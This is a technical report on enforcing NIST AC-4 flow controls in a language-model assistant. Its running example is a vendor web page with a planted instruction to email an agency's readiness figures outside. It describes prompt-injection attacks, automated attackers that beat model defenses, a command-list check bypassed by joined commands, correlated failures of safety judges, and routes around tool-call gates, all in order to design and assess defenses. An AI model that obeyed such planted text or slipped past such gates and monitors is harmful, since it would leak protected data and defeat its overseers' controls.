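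When injections are rare, even a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate can flag more harmless pages than injections. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains an injection and the detector catches 82 percent of injections. Out of 100,000 pages, it would catch 82 of the 100 injections and flag 999 harmless pages, or about twelve false alarms for every injection caught.

### What NIST's proof covers

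In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* announced that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts. If this result applies to AC-4's filters, no set of filters chosen under AC-4(8) can block every adversarial prompt.

The proof is in a paper by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these if prompts can have any length, because adding harmless words to an unacceptable prompt gives another one. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement T such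 that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is an unacceptable prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so T is true for infinitely many prompts x.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm T for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that x.
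4. This program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. For large n, it is therefore shorter than n.
5. The program would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction.

A companion theorem extends the conclusion to systems with finite context windows.

Vassilev counts adversarial prompt detection, output redaction and approval workflows as guardrails, so the paper is meant to cover every kind of filter discussed here. But the statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A filter can work without this information, because it only has to pass or block a text and can block anything it cannot clear. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would stop all adversarial prompts, though it would be useless in practice.

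So the theorem alone does not imply that some attack gets past every filter. The paper supports that conclusion mainly with examples of how ambiguous language misleads guardrails. These examples are a reason for caution about detectors that have to interpret free text, but they are much weaker evidence against a filter that passes only a few approved values.

NIST recommends searching constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails to block them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The miss rates in the detector tests justify this advice even without the proof.

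### Restricting the format

AC-4(14) requires filters to use fully enumerated formats, which specify what may pass, so the filters don't have to recognize attacks. AC-4(24) requires the system to parse incoming data into an internal normalized format and then regenerate it. NIST calls this one of the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks and many kinds of data exfiltration.

Normalization is good at removing content hidden in a file. It would reduce W to plain paragraphs and discard the scripts, but it would keep a planted line that looks like an ordinary sentence. All the injections in the BrowseSafe++ benchmark survive conversion from HTML to Markdown, a simple text format, though the researchers had to move some to another part of the page.

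Normalizing a single value can be as strict as enumeration. Code can parse a delivery date into a year, month and day, then write it out again, so no other text gets through. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies this idea to a whole agent by letting the isolated model that reads untrusted text return only certain types of data, such as numbers, to the model that acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) allows either this kind of constraint or the stored variables of Willison's dual-LLM pattern.

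Suppose the officer asks which of the eight seals on the agency's parts list the vendor recommends for a certain pump. An isolated model reads W and replies with a part number, and code passes the reply on only if it is one of the eight. If Y is the part number that gets through, then

I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone knows the answer, and I(W; Y) is the information that Y carries about W. The limit holds regardless of the page's length or content, but it depends on the rest of the design. If the code also reports invalid replies, there are nine possible outcomes and the limit rises to about 3.2 bits. Even without error reports, ten such questions about the same page could let through up to 30 bits.

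A free-text summary has a much higher limit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a summary of 100 tokens could carry up to 100 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 1,661 bits, enough for a new instruction. Restricting the data type does not always give a low limit either. A floating-point number typically takes up 64 bits, and the type-directed design lets the isolated model return several values at once, so the agency would also have to limit the number of values.

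An attacker can still cause harm through a three-bit answer. Suppose the pump needs seal PS-7, but someone alters the page so that the isolated model returns PS-2. The filter passes PS-2 because it is on the list, and the officer may order seals that don't fit. A stricter format would not help, because the wrong answer has the same form as the right one. The agency would need to check the answer against another source, such as the pump's maintenance record. The agency's second rule would also keep the part number out of any email unless the agency made an exception, because the number depends on a public page.

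### Using more than one filter

AC-4(27) requires redundant and independent filters for each type of data. NIST considers filters independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run in separate processes. Its example is a pair of JPEG filters that use libraries from different vendors.

What matters for security is whether the filters miss the same things. If two filters miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of the harmful text, and their misses have correlation φ, then the fraction that both miss is

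p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 10 percent of the text they should catch, together they miss 1 percent when their errors are independent (φ = 0) and 10 percent when their errors coincide (φ = 1). Errors may coincide if developers built both filters from the same base model, since text that causes errors in the base model could cause errors in both.

Filters that share no base model can also make the same mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of pattern-matching rules and four language-model judges on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent of those 560, and 5.2 percent got past both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one judge,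 which is close to what independence predicts.

Every pair of judges had correlated misses, including pairs from different companies. A pair from different companies could meet NIST's definition of independence and still provide much less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Some of the correlation probably comes from cases that are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) suggests caution about attributing correlated misses to a shared base model. In that study, two safeguards that read the same network had the most correlated failures, but their correlation was only 0.026 above the null baseline.

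A filter's own miss rate is also a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed. The agency should measure the misses and false alarms of its filters combined. Two filters that each flag 5 percent of harmless pages could together block up to 10 percent of them, because either filter can block a page.

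AC-4(28) requires a linear pipeline, in which data passes through the filters one after another and access controls prevent it from taking another route. For W, the pipeline might check the size and file type, decode any encoded text, normalize the page, run a detector, and only then add the text to the window. Decoding comes before detection because the detector may not recognize encoded text.

NIST warns that using parallel filters for a single type of data can let data bypass a filter. A developer might send W to the detector and the main model at the same time to save a second or two, planning to discard the answer if the detector flags the page. By then, the model may have asked to send an email and the application may have sent it. Text can also enter by a route that nobody thought to filter, such as a product description in the inventory tool's output.

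### When a person decides

AC-4(9) requires human review for the flows and conditions that the organization specifies. NIST expects filters wherever a decision can be automated. Where a decision cannot be fully automated, human review may replace or supplement the filters. The organization may also add reviews whenever it considers them necessary.

Under a more detailed Defense Department requirement, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), a cross-domain product must display the data in its native form, as the program that created it would, and wait for the reviewer's response before acting. The officer's assistant would therefore have to show the complete email, with its address and attachments, instead of the model's description of it.

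Reviewing an email in its native form may not be enough, since the email alone does not show what prompted it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the reviewer can recognize the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original restriction.

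The researchers had 80 volunteers make twelve decisions each, with one of four approval screens. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
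| Same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the difference between the last two screens is less certain, because the 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They did so after only a dozen decisions, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Real reviewers see far more requests and far fewer attacks.

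Over time, reviewers may also approve requests without thinking, as the CaMeL paper warned. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably safe. But in tests by Anthropic, reported by the website Hyrax, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89 percent. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells the automatic alternative.

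In a 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three participants read permission prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not explained what the command would do to the user's files.

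Asking users for approval less often may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. Some rejections are probably about the plan's quality, but they suggest that people read the plans.

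For the officer's assistant, the agency could reserve review for outside emails that depend on W, and show the reviewer the complete message and the passage that prompted it. Emails containing readiness figures should not reach the reviewer, because code can refuse them under the first rule. The Defense Department requirement also bars reviewers from bypassing other filters, so a tired officer's approval could not release the report.

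## What it takes to enforce a flow rule

AC-4 requires a system to enforce the agency's flow policy, but it does not specify how reliable the mechanism must be. Detectors and tired reviewers both let some forbidden text through. The strictest standard in the NIST catalog is AC-25, "Reference Monitor", which describes a mechanism that an attacker cannot bypass or alter.

### The reference monitor as a standard

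NIST gives a reason for each of AC-25's three conditions:

- The mechanism is always invoked, which prevents an attacker from bypassing it.
- It is tamperproof, which prevents an attacker from changing how it works.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing, which helps its developers find flaws that would stop it from enforcing the policy.

AC-4 does not require a flow mechanism to meet AC-25's conditions. AC-25 is not in the security baselines, and according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, it is also not in the privacy baseline or the baselines for operational technology, such as industrial control systems. NIST wrote it for access control policies and does not list it among the controls related to AC-4. Its conditions are still a good test of a flow mechanism, because an attacker who can bypass a check, alter it or exploit a hidden flaw in it can defeat any flow rule the check enforces.

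NIST also distinguishes deciding whether to allow a request from enforcing that decision, and under AC-24, "Access Control Decisions", separate components may do the two jobs. In the simplest design for the supply officer's assistant, the model does both.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

A developer can try to make the model itself ignore the planted line. The most basic method uses role markers, the tokens that separate the parts of the window. If the application encodes the vendor's page, W, as ordinary text, the vendor cannot forge these tokens. But the model can still follow an instruction placed between them.

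Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks the untrusted text. For example, code can put an unusual character between the words of W, and the system prompt can include an instruction never to obey text marked this way.

Also in 2024, Wallace and colleagues published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, on training models to prioritize instructions from more privileged sources. In a typical training example, a tool result might contradict the system prompt, and the model is rewarded for following the system prompt. *IH-Challenge* (2026) continues this work with a training dataset for frontier models, and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) covers how to diagnose and repair the failures that remain in reasoning models.

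*INFUSE*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested 19 models against planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 19.6 percent of attacked runs according to a judge model, and in 15.4 percent according to a simpler automatic check. The 19 include old models such as Claude 3 Haiku, so the average may overstate the risk with the newest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2 percent, but a spending limit cut its runs short.

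Explaining the policy in the prompt can considerably reduce violations. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) had models choose between an authorized action and one that took a protected value from attacker-controlled text. Open-weight models chose the unauthorized action in 196 of 300 cases without the explanation and 67 of 300 with it. For hosted models, including GPT-5.5, the number fell from 85 of 400 to zero.

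Zero in 400 is a strong result, but these attacks did not adapt to the models. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in the multi-agent tests of CaMeL, but Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past the model's defenses.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes one way to build such an attacker. A model trained by trial and error learns nothing from a target it never beats, so the researchers trained their attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. The attacker then succeeded against frontier models and state-of-the-art defenses, including on targets and benchmarks it had not seen in training.

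### Whether a trained tendency is enforcement

A model's trained behavior fails at least two of AC-25's conditions. W is an input to the same computation that determines whether the model obeys W, so whoever writes the page can tamper with the mechanism. The mechanism also consists of billions of parameters, which nobody can analyze completely. Trained behavior arguably meets the "always invoked" condition, since training affects everything the model writes.

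Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a proof that better training cannot solve the problem by itself:

1. Take two sessions in which the model receives exactly the same text and the same request.
2. In one session, a passage comes from someone with authority for the requested action. In the other, an attacker wrote the same passage.
3. A deterministic defense that uses only the text must make the same decision in both sessions.
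4. If it allows the action, it allows an unauthorized action in the attacker's session. If it refuses, it blocks an authorized action in the other.

The defense therefore needs a record of who wrote the passage. But the proof does not cover an application that puts the true author's name in a role marker, because the two windows would then differ. The remaining problem would be that, in practice, models do not reliably act on markers.

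A defender of the trained model could reply that AC-4 sets no maximum failure rate. NIST treats content filters as enforcement even though they make mistakes, and asks organizations only to consider how trustworthy the filters are. The defender could argue that if a detector that catches 82 percent of injections counts as enforcement, a model that resists 99 percent should too.

If an assessor accepts a detector built from a language model, the wording of AC-4 gives them no good reason to reject another model because it is too large or reads hostile text.

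But a filter is a separate step between a source and a destination. Under AC-4(8), the system has to act on the data after a filter failure, and it can record what it did. A model that ignores the planted line neither acts on the data nor records anything, and W stays in the window for the next call. *INFUSE* found that no model explicitly refused more than 1 percent of the time, so the system would rarely have a decision to log. AC-4 also calls for the system to enforce the agency's own authorizations, but the model's developer chose the ranking of sources and may change it in the next version.

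Training is useful because it reduces the number of bad proposals. But an agency should probably not name training as the mechanism that enforces either of its sample rules when ordinary code can check the same email.

### One decision at a tool-call gate

A tool-call gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action the model proposes. Suppose the planted line works and the model asks to email the readiness figures to the outside address. The gate handles the request as follows:

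1. The model writes a request for the email function, with a recipient, a subject and a body. Code parses the request and puts it in a standard form, for instance by replacing an alias with the full address.
2. The gate looks up the labels that code has kept for the session. The window contained the readiness report, D, and the vendor's page, W, so the call and all its arguments are controlled and untrusted.
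3. The gate looks up the policy for outgoing email. The request breaks both of the agency's sample rules.
4. The gate does not pass the request to the mail server. It returns a fixed refusal message, so that the model does not continue as if it had sent the email.
5. The gate writes a log entry.

The entry might look like this:

```
time        2026-12-04 14:07:31
user        supply officer
call        send_email
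recipient   external address; untrusted
body        fingerprint 9f2c...; controlled, untrusted
sources     S, U, D, W, T
policy      version 12, rules 1 and 2
result      refused
```

The log stores a fingerprint of the body because a full copy would put the readiness figures in another place that needs protection.

This process doesn't depend on recognizing the planted line or the figures, so paraphrasing them makes no difference. The drawback is label creep. The gate would also refuse the officer's harmless email about a meeting, for the same reasons.

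### Keeping every action behind the gate

A gate of this kind can be small, and the model cannot rewrite the gate's code or labels. It is harder to ensure that the gate is always invoked. The mail server must accept messages only from the gate, so no code the model can run may have access to the mail password. The guarantee does not cover any other route around the gate that stays open. Santos-Grueiro lists several, including helper functions, alternate network clients, package installation scripts, and bots that act on text in a comment.

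A gate can also miss part of what an action does. Zhou and colleagues describe a March 2026 bug in the programming agent Claude Code, which checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden commands. Even without the bug, a command that starts a short Python program could open a forbidden file, because the check does not analyze the program.

Some systems therefore put the check closer to the operating system. *Kairos* (2026) monitors all of an agent's input and output on the host computer, because a monitor on tool calls covers only the actions the agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, before they take effect.

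AgentBouncer allows or denies common requests from a preset list and refers the rest to a language model. If the model allows access to a file, it can extend that permission to everything in a folder that contains it. In AC-24's terms, the model makes the access decision and code enforces it. The check may be impossible to bypass, but relying on a model makes it too large to analyze.

### Whose permission an action needs

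Conflux takes its rules from the permissions an organization already has. Let X be the set of people and agents whose information reached a proposed action a. The gate allows the action only if

P(u, a) holds for every u in X,

where P(u, a) means that u currently has permission for a. Suppose the planted line told the assistant to file a purchase order. The officer may file orders for the agency, but the vendor may not, so the gate refuses once W has influenced the request. It needs no injection detector and no separate set of labels.

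Adding someone to X can only reduce the number of allowed actions, so the sequence of tasks matters. The assistant could file an order before reading the vendor's page, or read the page in an isolated subtask. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this exposure planning. This planning cannot help if the order depends on what the page says.

They prove that no action goes ahead without permission from everyone who influenced it, under five assumptions:

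- Every action passes through the gate.
- The records include everyone who influenced the action.
- The software correctly implements the rule.
- The gate checks the exact action again immediately before it runs.
- X is known and not empty.

The theorem does not cover messages. Conflux treats them as disclosures and applies separate checks for visibility and consent. The theorem would therefore cover the purchase order but not the planted email, so Conflux fits the agency's two rules less well than it first appears to.

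The precision of the records also affects how many tasks can be completed. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested this on 351 symbolic cases without a language model. The task could be completed securely in 208 of them, and 48 were vulnerable to an unauthorized action.

| Whose permission the gate checks | Secure tasks completed | Vulnerable cases that went through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
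| Everyone who may have written the information | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Imprecise records alone blocked 17 percent of the secure tasks. The loss with a real model is unknown, because the AgentDojo runs for Conflux involved only reading data, with no attempted actions that would have an outside effect.

### Checking each part of a call

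One decision about a whole call can be too coarse. The officer might reasonably let the vendor's page supply the delivery date for a calendar entry, but not choose whose calendar to change. Santos-Grueiro's system, Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), checks the parts of a call separately:

1. Code puts the proposed action into a standard form and records it in a manifest.
2. The gate checks that each protected field, such as a recipient or file path, has a source with authority over that field.
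3. If the tool will interpret some of the content, as a database interprets a command, the gate checks the exact effect.
4. The gate looks for an authorization to make this particular call.
5. It uses up that authorization and issues a lease for one execution.
6. The tool runs under the lease.

Any change to the action after approval also changes the manifest's fingerprint, and the gate then rejects the call.

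Untrusted text can fill a protected field only through a typed release, in which trusted code validates a narrow value for one destination. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the path field, but text from the log cannot determine which tool is called. The system also records used authorizations so that each works only once, which prevents a web page from making an assistant repeat an allowed action. In a set of 20 attacks, the full system rejected all 20, while a simplified gate without this record rejected 10.

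Many applications check only that a call has the right format, with valid field names and types. In Santos-Grueiro's 192 test cases, a format check let the unauthorized action run every time. CXI blocked every unauthorized action and still allowed the legitimate ones.

On 400 coding tasks, agents using CXI completed 231 and carried out no unauthorized action. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 lacked an authorized effect, and 35 ran but did not accomplish the task. The evaluation did not include a run without the gate, so those 61 tasks, about 15 percent of the total, are the best available estimate of how many tasks were lost to the gate. On AgentDojo, agents completed 199 of 720 tasks, but that total combines six setups and is weak evidence about the gate.

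Writing the policy also takes work. The one in these tests covered 24 tools and other destinations, with 149 fields and 141 validation tests. An audit recorded 18 findings, including approvals in ordinary language and values with no set destination, but none ultimately prevented the policy's use.

### Checking a program before it runs

Zhou and colleagues call the approach behind ELBA Language-Based Agent Control. It moves much of the check into a programming language, Haskell, whose type checker rejects any program that could break certain rules. For the officer's assistant, a developer could define two functions:

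```
contractAddress :: ContractId -> Mail TrustedAddress
sendEmail       :: TrustedAddress -> Text -> Mail ()
```

One function looks up an address in the agency's contract records and returns it as a `TrustedAddress`, the only type of address that `sendEmail` accepts. If no other function can produce a `TrustedAddress`, a program that tries to send mail to an address from the vendor's page fails the type check. Haskell's types also record what outside effects a program can have, so the model cannot get around `sendEmail` by opening its own network connection.

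W could still influence which contract the model looks up. ELBA controls this with LIO, an existing library that tracks labels while the program runs and stops forbidden writes. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs that contain agents. The guarantee extends to the application code around the model, which a gate on individual tool calls would not cover.

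In a test of 100 bibliography tasks, a similar restriction let ELBA write only entries from a trusted database. None of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

Flow rules caused a larger drop in task completion. In the worst-case injection test, ELBA completed 67 to 76 percent of tasks without policies and 40 to 48 percent with them. The type checker caused little of this drop, since the model needed only 0.13 retries per run on average.

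ELBA fits AC-25's size condition less well than a short label comparison does, because the agency would have to trust Haskell's large compiler and runtime. However, researchers have published proofs for the LIO library.

### Exceptions for refused work

*Kairos* points out that a monitor often lacks the information to tell whether an action is authorized. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Kairos can instead hold an action's effect and release it once the check is complete.

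*APPA* (2026) allows narrow exceptions to refusals. When a call breaks a rule, a separate authority examines the exact call and may approve it, within limits the organization set beforehand. The system logs the approval and sends the call in a single step, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different recipient. The agency could use this to send the officer's harmless meeting email without relaxing the session's labels. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, but using a model would bring back the earlier doubts about enforcement.

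### Harm that passes the gate

A gate at the tools does not check the answer shown on the officer's screen, so a false claim about a competitor's seals could still mislead the officer. If the agency treats the screen as a sink, code can withhold such text or label it with its source.

Permitted actions can also do harm. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares agents with reference agents that follow the same plan under the same monitor. Agents usually fail the comparison because of an injected call that the monitor allows but the reference agent could not have made. If the agency's policy let the assistant email approved vendors after reading a web page, the page could still determine which approved vendor received an order. Conflux's permissions likewise apply to kinds of action and do not establish that an amount or a recipient is safe.

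The gate also depends on the labels and records it receives. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents with a formally verified core, describes an attacker who takes over a trusted address directory. The directory returns the wrong address, and the monitor sends the message there, correctly following its rule. Verification also does not add rules that the agency forgot to write.

Omissions from records are harder to notice than false entries. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker-controlled gateway that forwards a genuine message from a trusted person but withholds another that conflicts with it. The records correctly name the author of the delivered message but omit the gateway, even though its selection changed what the model did.

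### Which flows each mechanism can control

On the transfer reading, where a flow is a movement between components, a gate can enforce the policy if the code that retrieves documents and fetches pages also has checks. Training the model cannot enforce it, because the application puts W in the window before the model runs. Training can make the model less likely to repeat D in an email, but it doesn't add a separate point at which to stop the transfer.

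A gate can also enforce the action reading for every sink it covers if the labels are correct. The labels link W to an email even when the email contains none of the page's words. Training only reduces how often the model proposes a forbidden action.

A gate that watches actions cannot enforce the influence reading. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) places its tool-call monitor in a line of research on safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up at some point in a single run. Detecting a violation of noninterference requires comparing runs with different versions of W. A gate can enforce a stricter substitute by refusing every action from a window that contained W, but W can still influence the text the model writes. Training acts inside the model, but it offers no guarantee for every version of W.

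With open-weight models, CXI can control some influence inside the model. While the model writes a protected field, such as a recipient, the software can set the attention scores for W's tokens to −∞. Since exp(−∞) = 0, those tokens receive no weight. But text that the model wrote after reading W may still carry W's influence into the field, so CXI's strictest version starts a fresh computation for each protected field, from a prompt that never contained W.

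An agency that uses a hosted model cannot inspect the model's attention scores. It can still generate the recipient field in a separate call and leave W out of that call's prompt.

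## How an assessor can test AC-4 on a language-model system

An agency that has built labels and a gate must still show an assessor that they work. NIST's guide for assessors, SP 800-53A, has a procedure for each control in the catalog. The guide's fifth revision came out in January 2022 (NIST, 2022). The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for agencies, uses Release 5.2.0 of both the controls and the procedures.

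### The procedure for AC-4

Each procedure divides a control into determination statements, which the assessor has to decide one by one. AC-4 has two, which appear in *AC*, a web copy of NIST's access control procedures:

- The organization has defined its information flow control policies, within the system and between connected systems.
- The system enforces approved authorizations for controlling flows, based on those policies.

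The assessor can gather evidence in three ways.

| Method | What the assessor does | What NIST lists for AC-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reviews or observes documents, mechanisms or activities | Access and flow control policies, procedures, architecture and design documents, configuration settings, the list of information flow authorizations, audit records, security and privacy plans |
| Interview | Holds discussions with individuals or groups | Administrators, developers, and staff responsible for security, privacy and their architecture |
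| Test | Runs a mechanism or activity under set conditions and compares the result with the expected one | Mechanisms that implement the flow policy |

Depth and coverage determine how much work this involves. According to *800-53a*, a set of notes on the guide, depth is the rigor of an examination, interview or test, and coverage is its breadth, including the number and types of items the assessor looks at. Each can be basic, focused or comprehensive. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022) describes the procedures as easy to tailor to an organization's risk tolerance. Basic testing treats the mechanism as a black box, whereas comprehensive testing requires detailed knowledge of it, including its source code. The supply officer's agency can give an assessor the source code of its gate, but probably not the internals of a commercial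 model.

An assessor gives each determination statement one of two findings. "Satisfied" means the result for that part of the control was fully acceptable. "Other than satisfied" means there may be a problem in how the control works or how the agency implemented it, or that the assessor had too little information to decide.

For the AC-4 enhancements, the 2014 edition of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* separates checks of what the organization has defined from checks of whether the system enforces it. Under AC-4(1), the assessor determines whether the organization has defined its flow policies, its labels, and the information, sources and destinations that carry those labels. The assessor then determines whether the system uses the labels to decide which flows to allow. Under AC-4(8), the organization must have defined its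 filters and the flows they control, and the system must apply the filters to those flows.

NIST has since replaced that edition, but the current controls contain the same elements. The current AC-4(8), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(8) Security And Privacy Policy Filters*, also covers filter failures, so an assessor now has to make a filter fail and check what the system does.

### How a vague policy can pass

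Suppose the agency's entire flow policy is "The system shall prevent unauthorized information flows." An assessment could go like this:

1. The assessor examines the policy and an approved list of firewall rules.
2. A network administrator explains in an interview that all web traffic goes through a proxy.
3. The assessor requests a forbidden website, and the proxy blocks it.
4. The assessor records both determination statements as satisfied.

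Each step follows the procedure, even though nobody has tested the context window. The 2014 edition tells assessors to "select from" its lists of evidence, and according to *800-53a*, assessors rarely need to apply every method to every item.

An assessor would have little basis for testing the assistant. A test compares actual behavior with expected behavior, and this policy does not specify what should happen when the model drafts an email after reading a web page.

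NIST clearly does not want assessments of this kind. When it released a draft of the current guide, NIST (2021) wrote that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". *800-53a* adds in its notes that the quality of the results depends on the reasons for choosing particular methods and items. A reviewer could therefore ask why the assessor tested the proxy and ignored the assistant. The assessor could also find the first statement "other than satisfied", because a policy that identifies no flows hardly defines anything. That would be the better finding, but the procedure does not require it.

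### Testing every decision of the gate

For the officer's assistant, the assessor can start with the gate. Suppose the gate decides each call from the context window's label and the tool the model requests. Two confidentiality labels and two integrity labels make four combinations. If the gate treats internal email, outside email and the screen as separate tools, there are five tools and 20 cases.

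| Label of the window | Web fetch | Inventory query | Email to a colleague | Email outside | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | allow | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Public, untrusted | allow | allow | refuse | refuse | allow with source |
| Controlled, trusted | refuse | allow | allow | refuse | allow |
| Controlled, untrusted | refuse | allow | refuse | refuse | allow with source |

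Most of these decisions follow from the agency's two sample rules, which keep readiness information inside the agency and prevent public web text from determining an email. Filling in the table also exposes gaps in the rules. For example, they forbid sending readiness information to an "outside address" but don't specify whether a web address counts. The table assumes it does, since the model could write a readiness figure into the address of a page. The requirement to show sources on the screen comes from neither rule.

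The assessor can test each case without involving the model:

1. Set up a test copy of the assistant, with an invented readiness report and a recorder in place of the mail server.
2. Give the session one of the four labels and submit a prepared tool call directly to the gate.
3. Compare the gate's decision with the table.
4. Check what the recorder received and whether the log entry is correct.

Ordinary code of this kind returns the same result for the same input, so one run per case is enough if the decision depends only on the label and the tool. The assessor has to read the code to confirm that it does. If the gate treats addresses from a fixed list differently from addresses the model writes, web fetch counts as two tools and the table grows to 24 cases.

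The 13 cases that the gate should allow are as important as the seven it should refuse. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that a defense that refuses everything prevents every unauthorized action but completes no task. A gate that had lost its connection to the label store might refuse everything and so pass all seven refusal tests.

Some likely faults lie outside the table, so the assessor should also try:

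- an email addressed to both a colleague and a stranger
- an alias that leads to an outside address
- a call with a missing label or an unknown tool
- two simultaneous calls, one of which should change the label that applies to the other
- a direct connection to the mail server from anywhere the model can run code

The table covers one call at a time, but a gate can also fail over a sequence of calls. For instance, a long conversation might lose its label when the application shortens it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt built an evaluator called SLED that explores every sequence a simplified model of a defense allows, up to a set length. SLED cannot show that the running software matches the simplified model, so the assessor would still need to replay some of the sequences on the test copy.

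### Tracing labels to their sources

All 20 decisions can be correct even if the labels they are based on are wrong, so the assessor needs to trace each piece of text from its source into the context window and check the label the code assigned to it.

| Route into the window | Expected label | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness report, D | Controlled, trusted | Retrieval copies a passage without the report's label |
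| Vendor's page, W | Public, untrusted | A cached copy comes back as agency data |
| Inventory output, T | Trusted stock counts, untrusted supplier descriptions | The whole result gets a trusted label |
| Saved note based on W | Untrusted | The memory store labels all notes as trusted |
| File name | Label based on who chose the name | The search tool lists it as its own output |
| Error message | Label based on any text it quotes | The application labels it as its own text |

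The last three routes are easy to miss because developers may not think of them as documents. A stranger can put an instruction in the name of an email attachment. A web server can include one in the message it returns for a missing page, and the fetch tool may copy that message into an error report.

An assessor can look for such routes by putting a different harmless marker, such as a random string of letters, in every field that an outsider can write to. The assessor then runs ordinary tasks, searches each assembled prompt for the markers, and checks their labels. A marker with a trusted label reveals a fault. If a marker never appears, the tasks may not have used that route. The model may also drop a marker when it paraphrases, so the assessor should check the labels of saved notes directly in the memory store.

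NIST's 2014 procedure for AC-16 distinguishes information in storage, in process and in transmission. An assistant's saved notes are in storage and its context window is in process, so both need correct labels. FedRAMP's text of AC-16(1) requires the system to associate labels with information "as information is created and combined". If the agency has selected AC-16(1), the assessor should see the window's label change when W joins D.

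### Paired runs for the model

An assessor can test the gate and the labels without the model. Testing the model is still useful because the policy allows untrusted text to influence some results, such as the answer on the screen. It also shows how many of the model's bad proposals would go through if someone later relaxed a rule.

In a paired test, only W changes:

1. Record a session up to the moment before W enters the window. Every run starts from this point.
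2. Add the vendor's honest page in half the runs and the page with the planted line in the other half. Put a harmless sentence of similar length in the honest page, so that the extra text alone does not cause a difference.
3. Let the model continue with simulated tools, and record each action it proposes before the gate decides.
4. Compare how often the model proposes each action, along with the recipients and other arguments.

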